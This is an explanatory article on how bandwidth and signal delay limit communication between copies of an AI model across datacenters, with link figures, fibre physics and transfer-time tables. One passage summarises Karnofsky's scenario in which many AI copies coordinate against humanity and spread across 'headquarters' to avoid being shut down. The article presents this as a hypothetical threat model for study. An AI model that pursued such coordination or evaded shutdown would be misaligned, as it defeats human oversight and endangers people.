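# Network limits on communication between AI instances in different datacenters

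## The claim that copies of an AI communicate better than people

Network capacity and distance limit how fast copies of one AI model can exchange information. These limits are tightest when the copies run in different datacenters, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run their models. Connections between chips in one rack can carry thousands of times more data per second than a typical connection between distant datacenters. Signals also take time to travel between cities, and spending more money can't eliminate that delay.

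Network limits matter because several writers argue that a large group of copies of an AI model would learn and coordinate far better than the same number of equally able people. People pool what they know by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a good deal of information. Copies of a model are identical sets of numbers running on interchangeable hardware, so one copy could in principle send its internal numbers directly to another.

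### How a model runs and learns

Present-day chatbots are neural networks, which consist of very many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, uses pictures of birds to explain weights. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he first describes a unit with positive weights to a column of three pixels and negative weights to the three pixels beside them. The unit responds strongly only where the first column is brighter than the second, so it detects an edge. Later units combine edges into a possible beak or eye, and others combine beak and eye into a head. Nobody could choose a billion weights by hand, so developers use training to set them.

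In each training step, the computers run a batch of examples through the network, measure how wrong the outputs are, and work out in which direction and how strongly to move each weight to reduce the error. The list of these changes is the gradient. The computers then shift the weights a little in that direction and take the next batch. A gradient has one entry per weight, so it is about as big as the model itself.

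This arithmetic runs on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread its weights over several, which pass intermediate results to each other for every word. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own conversation or task. Many instances can share the same accelerators and stored weights. Two instances are copies of each other if they started from the same weights, wherever they run.

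### Versions of the claim

Hinton's version starts from a difference between computers and brains. Any suitable digital computer can run the same program identically, whereas the connection strengths in a brain work only with that brain's own neurons. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) describes a May 2023 talk in which he drew this contrast. In the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton writes that knowledge held in brain-like hardware can be passed on only when a student learns to mimic a teacher's outputs, which is slow. Thousands of identical digital agents can instead study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes, so that every agent benefits from all the data.

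In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave at Queen's University, says he put a sentence between people at roughly 100 bits. According to the same summary, he also imagined a thousand students who each take one course and all end up knowing the content of all thousand courses.

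A trillion divided by a hundred is ten billion, which fits the "billions of times more efficiently" in the same summary. The abstract for a talk he gave in June 2025, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, uses "millions". The discrepancy is understandable, because ten billion is the ratio of two message sizes and doesn't account for the time needed to send them. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second in any language, so a person would need about 800 years to speak a trillion bits. The time the copies would need depends on what connects them. A trillion bits is also a low estimate of the message size, because it allows one bit per connection and developers commonly store a weight in 8 or 16. It also measures the numbers sent rather than the knowledge gained, which can differ because a sentence can draw on everything the speaker and listener already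 share.

Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, credits Hinton with the argument and tries to turn it into a rate of learning. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, projects the properties of a hypothetical language model of 2030. Copies of it would talk to users, learn something from each conversation and send gradient updates to a central server, which would average them and update every copy. He estimates in two ways how many copies could take part:

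- From computing power: he expects the resources that train the model to be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasts less than 1.2 years, the same chips can afterwards run about 1.5 million copies.
- From demand: ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he guesses that they asked for about 50,000 person-days of text each day. Twenty times that is a million.

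A million copies would collect a million days of experience every day. Steinhardt calls this 2,500 years (division by 365 gives closer to 2,700).

Steinhardt names three things that determine how fast the copies learn: the number of copies, how quickly they acquire data, and whether learning can use so much data in parallel. The last could have undermined the estimate, because averaging over more examples eventually stops helping. He answers that developers already train on batches in the millions, and that theory predicts little loss below a certain "critical batch size". He does not list the connection between the copies and the server as a factor.

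The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most sweeping version of the claim, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs as capable as people. At its centre is "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, which keeps creating smaller specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn. The copies communicate through latent representations, meaning the numbers inside the network, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because dealing with outsiders costs more than organising the same work internally. Patel concludes that a firm whose members understand each other perfectly should grow much larger than any firm today. He calls the essay loose talk and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms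 will work.

These claims bear on scenarios in which AIs outcompete people because there are so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that the first roughly human-level AI is trained around 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that if those copies coordinated against humanity, they would be dangerous even if they were no cleverer than people.

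Karnofsky's argument does not depend on AIs exchanging internal numbers directly. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilization using only the Internet. Hundreds of millions of workers who could only write to each other would have many of the troubles of any organisation that size. If they could also merge what they learn, each would gain from the experience of all the rest. Karnofsky notes that people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers stand, and that the AIs might therefore split up across many "headquarters". This would protect them from shutdown, but they would then have to communicate over long-distance links.

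### Text, internal states and weights

Patel lists three ways mega-Sundar could absorb what its copies know: explicit summaries, shared latent representations, and direct changes to the weights. These involve messages of very different sizes, but people who talk about copies "sharing knowledge" often don't distinguish between them.

AI instances can communicate through text, as people do. One instance writes tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and other instances read them. The messages are small, and any model can read them, even one with entirely different weights. The usual complaint against text is that whatever the sender leaves out is lost, which is why Patel expects something better. He partly retracts this in a footnote, suggesting that compressing a thought into discrete tokens may force the sender to turn information into insight, so AI firms may want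 to keep the bottleneck, though perhaps with tokens that belong to no human language.

A model's internal states hold more information than the text it writes. As the model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. To avoid repeating computation, it stores some of this work, the attention keys and values for every token it has read or written, in a KV cache. An instance that received another's complete KV cache could continue as if it had read everything the sender had read. This works only if both instances have the same weights, because the numbers have meaning only within the network that computed them. The receiver gains the sender's current context, but its underlying skills do not change.

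Only an exchange of weights, or of weight changes, passes on lasting learning. Hinton and Steinhardt have this channel in mind. It has the largest messages, since an uncompressed update contains a number for every weight in the model. It also requires the copies to change their weights as they work. Developers do this routinely during training, when many replicas of a model process different data and average their gradients over networks built for the purpose. Hinton's example, that chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person, describes training. In ordinary use a chatbot's weights stay fixed. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), told a conference in Shanghai that the full power of experience would require continual learning, "which we don't yet have", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is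 entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Steinhardt's million copies, all learning from their users at once, are therefore a forecast. It is also uncertain whether averaging still works when the copies have learned very different things.

### Bandwidth, latency and transfer time

Two properties of a link decide how long a message takes. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second. Latency is the time before the first bit arrives. The two can come apart completely: a truck full of hard drives has a very high bandwidth and a latency of hours. A company can buy more bandwidth by laying more cable, but the part of latency that comes from distance stays, because no signal travels faster than light. Together they give the formula

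transfer time = latency + message size / bandwidth

On a link with a latency of 0.05 seconds and a bandwidth of 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second, or 100 Gb/s, Hinton's trillion bits take 10.05 seconds to arrive, of which 10 seconds is transmission time. His 100-bit sentence takes 0.05 seconds plus a billionth of a second. With ten times the bandwidth, the trillion bits would arrive in 1.05 seconds, but the sentence would still take about 0.05 seconds. Transfer time therefore depends mostly on bandwidth for large messages such as weights, and on latency for short ones such as text.

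Latency also matters more for faster instances. Steinhardt thinks an operator could run the 2030 model he describes at 125 times human speed by paying more for each unit of computation. An instance running at that speed would lose as much thinking time in a 0.05-second wait as a person loses in about six seconds.

None of these versions of the claim includes a link speed, and the results vary widely with the speed a reader assumes. In a 2023 lecture at the University of Oxford, Neil Lawrence put fast speech at about 2,000 bits a minute, or 33 bits per second, which is close to the benchmark of 39. He said that machines communicate about a million times faster, which would be 33 million bits per second, no faster than a modest home internet connection. Hinton's trillion bits would take over eight hours at that rate, compared with ten seconds on the link in the example.

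Steinhardt's central server has the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a million copies each sent it a trillion bits, the server would have to receive 10<sup>18</sup> bits for every round of averaging, which would take nearly four months at 100 Gb/s. A practical system would combine updates before they reached the server. Instances that share accelerators can pool their updates before sending them out of the datacenter, and machines along the route can add updates together instead of forwarding each one. How much traffic this avoids depends on how many copies are near each other.

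Patel's comparison also assumes that the AI workers are close together. He likens their communication to the way the layers of a network like GPT-4 interact. Those layers normally run on the same accelerator or on accelerators a few metres apart, joined by the fastest links available, while the AI workers of a company the size of Google would be spread over datacenters on several continents.

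## Bandwidth and delay from the rack to the undersea cable

Data that passes between AI instances on different continents crosses several kinds of network. The fastest, called the scale-up link, connects the accelerators in one rack, a cabinet about two metres tall. A scale-out network connects the racks in one datacenter. Wide-area links, which are fibre-optic cables tens to thousands of kilometres long, connect datacenters to each other.

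Manufacturers' figures for these links are easy to misread. Manufacturers usually give scale-up speeds in bytes per second and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits. They often add the traffic in both directions together, although a message travels in only one. Some figures cover a single accelerator and others a whole rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a description of the company's newest datacenters, says each rack "provides 1.8 TB of GPU-to-GPU bandwidth", but that is the two-way speed of one accelerator, and the rack's total is about 130 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second.

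NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 accelerators, which exchange data over NVLink 6, the company's scale-up link. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per accelerator and 216 TB/s for the rack. Both figures count the two directions together, so one accelerator can send 1.5 TB/s, or 12 terabits per second (Tb/s). For the scale-out network, NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s per accelerator, again in both directions, or 1.8 Tb/s each way. The scale-up link is therefore nearly seven times as fast.

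Many pages give higher figures for NVLink 6. NVIDIA announced it at 3.6 TB/s, and its NVLink page lists that number as preliminary. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, the company lowered the listed speed without an announcement, and archived copies of the page show that the change happened between 1 and 11 September 2026. The same edit raised the scale-out figure by 12.5% from 1.6 Tb/s.

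The table below lists one-way bandwidth and round-trip time. The fibre figures come from *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), and the home upload speed comes from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025). Delays inside a datacenter are rough typical values. Delays over fibre between datacenters are the shortest that the cable's length allows.

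| Link | Length | Bandwidth, one way | Counted per | Round-trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up link (NVLink 6) | under 2 m | 12 Tb/s | accelerator | 1–3 microseconds |
| Scale-out network | up to about 1 km | 1.8 Tb/s | accelerator | 5–20 microseconds |
| Between sites in one region | up to 100 km | about 25 Tb/s | fibre pair | up to 1 ms, plus equipment |
| Between regions on land | 1,000–4,500 km | 20–60 Tb/s | fibre pair | at least 10–45 ms |
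| Undersea cable across the Atlantic | about 6,500 km | 20–40 Tb/s | fibre pair | at least 65 ms |
| Home internet, upload | varies | 60 Mb/s (0.00006 Tb/s) | household | often 10–50 ms |

Long links are slow for AI because there are few of them and very many accelerators share each one. Dunant, a Google cable from Virginia to France, has 12 fibre pairs and a capacity of about 250 Tb/s. Each pair carries more data than one accelerator's NVLink connection, but the 72 accelerators in one Vera Rubin rack can together send 864 Tb/s to each other, more than three times the capacity of the whole cable. If 100,000 accelerators shared Dunant equally, each could send 2.5 Gb/s, 4,800 times less than over NVLink. Each could send much faster if fewer needed to send at once.

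### Why bandwidth becomes scarce with distance

Inside a rack, data travels over copper wires, which use little power and seldom fail. But a fast electrical signal degrades quickly as the wire gets longer, which limits copper to under 2 metres in practice, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*. For longer connections, datacenters use optical cables, which reach tens of metres or more but need far more power and fail up to 100 times as often. Designers therefore fit as many accelerators as possible into each rack. A rack in Microsoft's newest datacenters draws about 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling to remove the heat.

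The reduction in NVLink 6 bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s seems to have had a similar cause. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes it to signal quality. NVIDIA reportedly could not keep the signal clean at 56 gigahertz and went back to 47. This explanation is plausible because the frequency and the bandwidth both fell by about a sixth.

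Researchers at Microsoft are developing an optical link, MOSAIC, to get around the limits of copper. It uses hundreds of slow channels with microscopic LEDs instead of a few fast laser channels. The researchers expect it to reach 50 metres and use up to 68% less power. It could extend the fastest tier from one rack to many, but not to another datacenter.

Longer distances require different equipment. Light fades as it travels through glass, so a long route needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 km, as Patel and colleagues explain. Some routes of several thousand kilometres also need regeneration, in which a machine converts the light to an electrical signal, cleans it up and retransmits it with a new laser. The transponders that put data onto such a line cost much more and use more power than the transceivers that plug into a datacenter switch. For intermediate distances of roughly 120 to 500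 km, companies increasingly buy compact "ZR" transceivers that fit directly into the switch.

Long fibres are expensive to equip, so operators send far more data over each one than they would inside a building. An 800 Gb/s transceiver in a datacenter often spreads its data over eight fibre pairs at 100 Gb/s each. A long-distance system carries 20 Tb/s or more over one pair, partly by sending a separate stream of data on each of many wavelengths of light. Patel and colleagues give the example of a system with 152 wavelengths, which at 800 Gb/s each would carry 121.6 Tb/s.

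The system also packs several bits into each symbol, the smallest distinct piece of the signal. The 16-QAM scheme uses 16 wave shapes, so each symbol carries 4 bits. Light can vibrate in two perpendicular directions, called polarizations, and sending a separate signal in each doubles this to 8 bits.

There is a limit to how much one fibre can carry. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum rate for error-free data. For a fibre with two polarizations, it is approximately

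capacity = 2 × W × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

where W is the width of the band of frequencies in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The band that long-distance systems use most is about 4.4 trillion hertz wide. If the signal is 10 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is about 30 Tb/s. If it is 100 times as strong, the capacity is about 59 Tb/s, and each further doubling of the signal adds only about 9 Tb/s. Every amplifier along the route adds noise, so a long fibre has a lower limit than a short one. Stronger lasers help only up to a point, because intense light interacts with the glass and distorts the signal. Opening a second band, as in the example with 152 wavelengths, roughly doubles the total.

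Beyond that limit, a company needs more fibres, which cost much less on land than at sea. On land, most of the expense is permits and digging, so Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 fibre pairs from Phoenix to Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200. Builders in American cities often put hundreds or thousands of pairs in a trench and leave many unused for years. In some cities elsewhere, fibre is so scarce that a company may get only two to four pairs. At sea, each additional pair makes the cable more expensive to buy and lay, and its amplifiers need electricity that the operator must supply from the shore. The groups of companies that finance undersea cables therefore often choose 8 to 12 pairs.

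To remove the bandwidth penalty between two sites altogether, every accelerator at one site must be able to send to the other at its full scale-out speed. For 100,000 accelerators at 1.8 Tb/s each, this requires 180,000 Tb/s, or 180 petabits per second (Pb/s). At 40 Tb/s per fibre pair, the link would need 4,500 pairs and, at each end, 225,000 transponders of 800 Gb/s. This is physically possible on land, but it would be very expensive compared with sending less data.

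Patel and colleagues expected much less bandwidth in 2024, when they thought companies could soon reach about 5 Pb/s between sites in one region and 1 Pb/s between regions. If 100,000 accelerators shared 1 Pb/s, each would have 10 Gb/s, which is 1/180 of its bandwidth on the scale-out network and 1/1,200 of its bandwidth over NVLink. Patel and colleagues still believed delay would be the limiting factor in the long run, because adding fibre is cheap once the trench is dug.

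### What companies have built between datacenters

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated optical network called the AI WAN (wide-area network). The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Within each site, a single network can connect hundreds of thousands of accelerators at 800 Gb/s each. Microsoft says it is connecting sites because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space that one facility can supply.

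Microsoft says that it added more than 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that some of this fibre is new and some is existing fibre that the company repurposed. The telecom industry usually counts every strand separately, so a 700-mile cable with 144 strands would account for about 100,000 fibre miles. An outsider can therefore infer little from the total about the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta, and the *Infinite scale* announcement gives no figure for it. Microsoft says that customers can divide their traffic between the scale-up, scale-out and wide-area networks according to what the traffic needs, which implies that the wide-area link doesn't perform as well as the network inside a building.

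Google has built some of its largest AI sites close to each other. Patel and colleagues describe three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. A second group of three is near Columbus, Ohio. Companies can lay thousands of fibre pairs over such distances without all the equipment that long-haul links need, and light covers 50 miles of fibre in about 0.4 ms.

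Google's latest design has a scale-up network within each group of accelerators, called a pod, and a scale-out network called Virgo that connects the pods. A third network, Jupiter, handles access to storage and traffic between sites. Google Cloud says that with Virgo it can connect 134,000 of its TPU 8t accelerators in one datacenter, and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. According to DataCenterNews, Virgo carries up to 47 Pb/s between the two halves of the network. Divided among 134,000 chips, that is less than 1 Tb/s each. The figure is for the network inside one datacenter, so it can't be used to judge the connections between sites.

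### The delay that distance imposes

Light travels at about 300,000 km/s in a vacuum. In glass it is slower by a factor of nearly 1.5, which leaves about 200,000 km/s. The smallest possible delay over a distance of 1,000 km of ordinary fibre is therefore

1,000 km / 200,000 km/s = 0.005 s = 5 ms

in each direction, or 10 ms for a round trip. Patel and colleagues calculate 43.2 ms for a round trip between the coasts of the United States, using a slightly higher speed of 208,188 km/s. Their result corresponds to about 4,500 km of fibre, and they note that the equipment along the route would add to it. Between Wisconsin and Atlanta the minimum is about 11 ms.

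Actual round trips take longer, though on the best routes the difference is small. Hibernia Express, a cable that opened in 2015 and whose main customers were financial traders, had a round trip of just under 59 ms between New York and London. The cities are about 5,570 km apart, so the minimum for a fibre along the shortest path is about 56 ms. Ordinary connections between them take around 70 ms. Microsoft's published measurements between its cloud datacenters in Virginia and California are also around 70 ms, nearly twice the minimum of about 40 ms. Cables follow roads, railways and coastlines, so they are longer than the direct path, and every router on the way adds a little delay.

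Operators can reduce delay by paying for straighter routes, better equipment or hollow-core fibre. Light in hollow-core fibre travels through air or a vacuum at almost its full speed, so the delay is about a third lower than in conventional fibre. Microsoft bought Lumenisity, a maker of hollow-core fibre, in 2022. Even a perfect hollow-core link would take 3.3 ms per 1,000 km each way.

Delay matters even inside a datacenter. Microsoft calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in connecting accelerators and built its Fairwater datacenters with two storeys to place racks closer together. A hundred metres of cable adds half a microsecond each way, which is noticeable when a message within a datacenter takes a few microseconds but negligible on a link between cities.

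### Keeping a long link full

Delay can also reduce the bandwidth that a link delivers in practice. In most transfers the receiver confirms what has arrived, and the sender keeps a copy of everything until the confirmation comes back, in case some of it gets lost. To keep the link busy, the sender must have enough unconfirmed data on its way to fill a whole round trip. This amount is the bandwidth-delay product:

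data in flight = bandwidth × round-trip time

To use a link's full bandwidth, a program must be able to have unconfirmed data in transit equal to the bandwidth multiplied by the round-trip time. For a 100 Gb/s link inside a datacenter with a round-trip time of 10 microseconds, that is 1 million bits, or 125 kilobytes. For a long-distance link with the same bandwidth and a 50 ms round trip, it is 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. A program that allows only 125 kilobytes of unconfirmed data could use the full bandwidth inside the datacenter, but on the long link it would have to wait 50 ms for confirmation after every 125 kilobytes. This would limit it to 20 Mb/s, or 1/5,000 of the link's bandwidth.

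Engineers can fix this by giving the sender a bigger memory, but lost data is harder to deal with. Networks divide data into packets of about 1,500 bytes, and a router that receives more packets than it can forward discards some. Under the classic version of TCP, the internet's standard method of transfer, a sender that notices a loss halves its speed and then raises it by one packet per round trip. The longer the round trip, the longer the recovery takes. Matthew Mathis and colleagues worked out the average speed in 1997:

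speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √loss rate)

If the network loses one packet in 10,000, a single connection can reach about 14 Gb/s with a round-trip time of 0.1 ms, but only about 28 Mb/s at 50 ms, no matter how fast the link is. To fill a 100 Gb/s link at 50 ms, the connection could lose no more than about one packet in 120 billion, or one every four hours.

Large companies can avoid such speeds by opening many connections at once, using newer methods that do not slow down at every loss, and keeping other traffic off their private fibre. Microsoft describes the AI WAN as free of congestion. Long links are a particular problem for InfiniBand, a common scale-out technology for AI, because it must deliver packets in exact order. Patel and colleagues note that any failure forces it to resend data, and a long link has thousands of times more data in flight that may need resending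 than a link inside a datacenter. NVIDIA sells a version of InfiniBand for distances up to 40 km, but in 2024 Patel and colleagues knew of no AI lab that used it. Even Microsoft, which relies heavily on InfiniBand, uses Ethernet between datacenters.

NVIDIA sells Ethernet equipment for this purpose called Spectrum-XGS. It adjusts its handling of congestion to the length of the link, according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025). This helps because a sender 5,000 km away learns of congestion only after the signal has crossed the whole distance, and by then it has sent hundreds more megabytes. NVIDIA claims that the equipment nearly doubles the performance of its software for exchanging data between accelerators, and it named the cloud company CoreWeave as one of the first customers. For the wider Spectrum-X product line, NVIDIA claims 95% of the theoretical throughput in a very large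 cluster, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary Ethernet. Such improvements recover capacity that a badly managed network would waste, but they do not make the signal arrive sooner.

### How a fixed delay affects a faster mind

The faster a mind thinks, the longer the same delay would seem to it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that light is about a million times as fast as a jet plane. To a digital mind that ran a million times faster than a human one, a signal's trip around the world would therefore seem to take about as long as the same trip by jet seems to a person. He suggests that very fast minds that need to interact often, such as members of a team, might move to computers in the same building.

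The economist Robin Hanson uses the same reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of "ems", or software emulations of human brains. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. He thinks ems would gather in a few dense cities, partly because of signal delay.

The delay that a mind experiences is the real delay multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human. The first row of the table uses a round-trip time typical of a datacenter, the second uses the minimum for 100 km of fibre, the third uses the measured time between Virginia and California, and the last uses the minimum for the opposite side of the Earth.

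| Where the other mind is | Real round trip (as at human speed) | At 100 times human speed | At 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datacenter | 0.01 ms | 1 ms | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 km away | 1 ms | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Virginia to California | 70 ms | 7 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Opposite side of the Earth | 200 ms | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |

The International Telecommunication Union recommends a delay of no more than 150 ms in each direction for a telephone call to feel natural. Light in fibre travels 30,000 km in that time, so people can talk comfortably with anyone on Earth. For a mind running at 100 times human speed, the equivalent limit would be 300 km. At 10,000 times, it would be 3 km, about the size of a large datacenter campus, and equipment delays would reduce it further. Steinhardt projects that a language model in 2030 could run at 125 times human speed.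 At that speed, it could hold a natural conversation within a region but not across a continent.

How much this delay matters depends on how often a mind needs a reply before it can continue. Suppose a mind in Virginia and another in California both run at 10,000 times human speed. If one needs an answer after every minute of its own thinking, it works for 6 ms and then waits 70 ms, so it spends 92% of its time waiting. At 100 times human speed it would wait about 10% of the time, and a person would wait 0.1%. A mind at 10,000 times human speed that needs an answer only once per eight-hour working day, by its own clock, works for 2.9 seconds before each wait, so it spends just over 2% of its time waiting. Bostrom's and Hanson's conclusion that fast minds would move close together therefore applies most strongly to work that needs frequent replies.

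Network delay would take away much of the advantage of thinking faster in a conversation between distant minds. Suppose two people connected by a link with a 70 ms round trip each think for 5 seconds before answering, so that each exchange includes 10 seconds of thought. Two minds that think 100 times faster would finish the same conversation only 59 times faster. At 10,000 times human speed they would finish it 142 times faster, and with instantaneous thought, 144 times faster. Inside one datacenter, minds at 10,000 times human speed would keep 99% of their advantage. Over the longer link, thinking even faster would add little to a conversation of this kind, though the minds would still converse far faster than people.

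The argument also depends on waiting being lost time, which is more true of a person than of an AI instance. While one instance waits for a message, the accelerators can run others, so the operator loses little computing power. The waiting instance could also start working from the most likely answer and discard the work if it guessed wrong. Neither approach helps with a task in which every step depends on the previous reply. A thousand such steps between Virginia and California would take at least 70 seconds, however fast the instances run.

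## What copies can send each other and how long it takes

The data one copy of a model could send another ranges from a single token, which takes 17 bits, to the full weights of a large model, which take about 8 trillion bits.

### Text

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, its vocabulary. To name one of 128,000 possible tokens, the sender needs

log<sub>2</sub>(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

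An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a page of 500 words comes to about 670 tokens, or 11,000 bits (1.4 kilobytes). Most software sends text as characters, which roughly doubles the size. A context of 128,000 tokens, about as long as a 300-page novel, takes only 272 kilobytes.

### Hidden states and KV caches

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next for each token. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of these activations by multiplying the number of sequences, the tokens in each, the model's width (the length of the list) and the bytes per number. Meta's open model Llama-3-70B has a width of 8,192. At 2 bytes per number, the hidden state of one token at one layer takes about 16 kilobytes, 7,700 times as much as the token itself.

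The KV cache is bigger still, because it holds keys and values from many layers. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the standard formula:

bytes per token = 2 × L × n × d × b

The 2 stands for one key and one value, L is the number of layers, n is the number of key-value pairs each layer keeps per token, d is the length of each key or value, and b is the number of bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B the result is

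2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A context of 128,000 tokens therefore fills 42 GB.

Developers have since made the cache much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 compresses each layer's keys and values into one shorter list and needs 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 keeps keys and values for every token in only some of its layers. The other layers keep a recurrent state, a running summary that stays the same size as the context grows. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) puts the growing part of Kimi-K3's cache at 27,648 bytes per token, or 9,072 when the operator rounds the numbers to about 4 bits each.

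DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, has the smallest cache per token. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, reports 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than the company's first model. Three savings multiply together: consecutive tokens share an entry, layers reuse each other's entries, and each number takes about 4 bits. At this size, 128,000 tokens take 114 megabytes. The model also keeps a separate, fixed-size detailed memory of the most recent tokens, which a receiver can approximately rebuild by rereading those tokens. DeepSeek-AI mainly wanted to make long contexts cheaper to serve, but the same savings make a cache much easier to send.

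### Adapters and full weights

The size of a model's full weights is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte (TB). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748 billion parameters, including a 196-billion-parameter lookup memory, so at the same precision it would take up about 0.75 TB.

A copy that has learned something new may not need to send all its weights. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, a developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product is the change to the original. They contain

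r × (m + n)

numbers, where the developer chooses r, the rank. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million. Adapters of rank 16 for all the main matrices of Llama-3-70B would contain about 207 million numbers and take 0.41 GB at 2 bytes each, 0.3% of the model's 140 GB. A higher rank can store a more complicated change and takes proportionally more space. The receiver must already have the original weights, and whether an adapter made by one copy helps another that has since learned different things is a separate question.

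### Transfer times

The table uses one-way delays of 1 microsecond (µs) for the scale-up link, 5 µs for the scale-out network, 35 ms for the wide-area link and 15 ms for the home connection. If 50,000 accelerators shared Google's Dunant cable equally, each would get 5 Gb/s.

| Message | Size | Scale-up link, 12 Tb/s | Scale-out network, 1.8 Tb/s | Wide-area link, 5 Gb/s | Home upload, 60 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
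| One token | 17 bits | 1 µs | 5 µs | 35 ms | 15 ms |
| Page of text | 1.4 kB | 1 µs | 5 µs | 35 ms | 15 ms |
| Text of a 128,000-token context | 272 kB | 1.2 µs | 6 µs | 35 ms | 51 ms |
| KV cache of that context, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.11 GB | 0.08 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.2 s | 15 s |
| LoRA adapter, Llama-3-70B | 0.41 GB | 0.3 ms | 1.8 ms | 0.7 s | 55 s |
| KV cache of that context, Llama-3-70B | 42 GB | 28 ms | 0.19 s | 67 s | 93 minutes |
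| A trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 0.7 s | 4.4 s | 27 minutes | 37 hours |

Sending a novel's worth of text over the wide-area link takes barely longer than sending a single token. The largest messages take 2,400 times as long over this link as over the scale-up link.

These times are for one accelerator sending alone. A model with a trillion weights is split across several accelerators, and each can send its part at the same time. Eight accelerators would need about 0.6 seconds to send the whole model over the scale-out network.

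The 27 minutes needed to send a full copy also matter less than they seem to, because a company has to send the weights to a new datacenter only once. Machines there can then copy the weights to each other over the local network, and many instances can share each copy, so the company could start a million instances at the second site after that one transfer. To duplicate a particular instance in the middle of its work, the company would also have to send that instance's context.

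### Sending a cache or rebuilding it

An instance's tokens and the model's weights normally determine its KV cache, so the instance can share its whole context with an exact copy by sending only the tokens. The copy rebuilds the cache by reading them. The rebuilt numbers may differ slightly because accelerators round differently depending on how they group calculations, but they hold the same information.

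This somewhat weakens the claim in *What fully automated firms will look like* that it is hard to beat "lossless latent representations" sent to an exact copy. A complete transcript, including all the reasoning the sender wrote for itself, is just as lossless and hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times smaller. Text loses information when the sender writes a summary, as a person has to. The drawback of sending the complete transcript is the computation the receiver needs to read it.

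The difference in size between caches and tokens grows with the amount of experience. *KV-LTM* (2026) considers an assistant that keeps its caches as long-term memory and handles 30,000 tokens a day. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same cache size per token as Llama-3-70B, a year's caches would take up 3.59 TB and the tokens 23 MB. At 5 Gb/s, sending the caches would take over an hour and a half, while sending the tokens would take less than a tenth of a second.

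Sending the cache saves time only if the receiver would take longer to rebuild it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports measurements of an internal trillion-parameter model running on eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Reading 128,000 tokens took 7.4 seconds and produced a 2.4 GB cache. A 5 Gb/s link would carry this cache in 3.9 seconds, about half the time needed to rebuild it, but a home connection would take more than five minutes.

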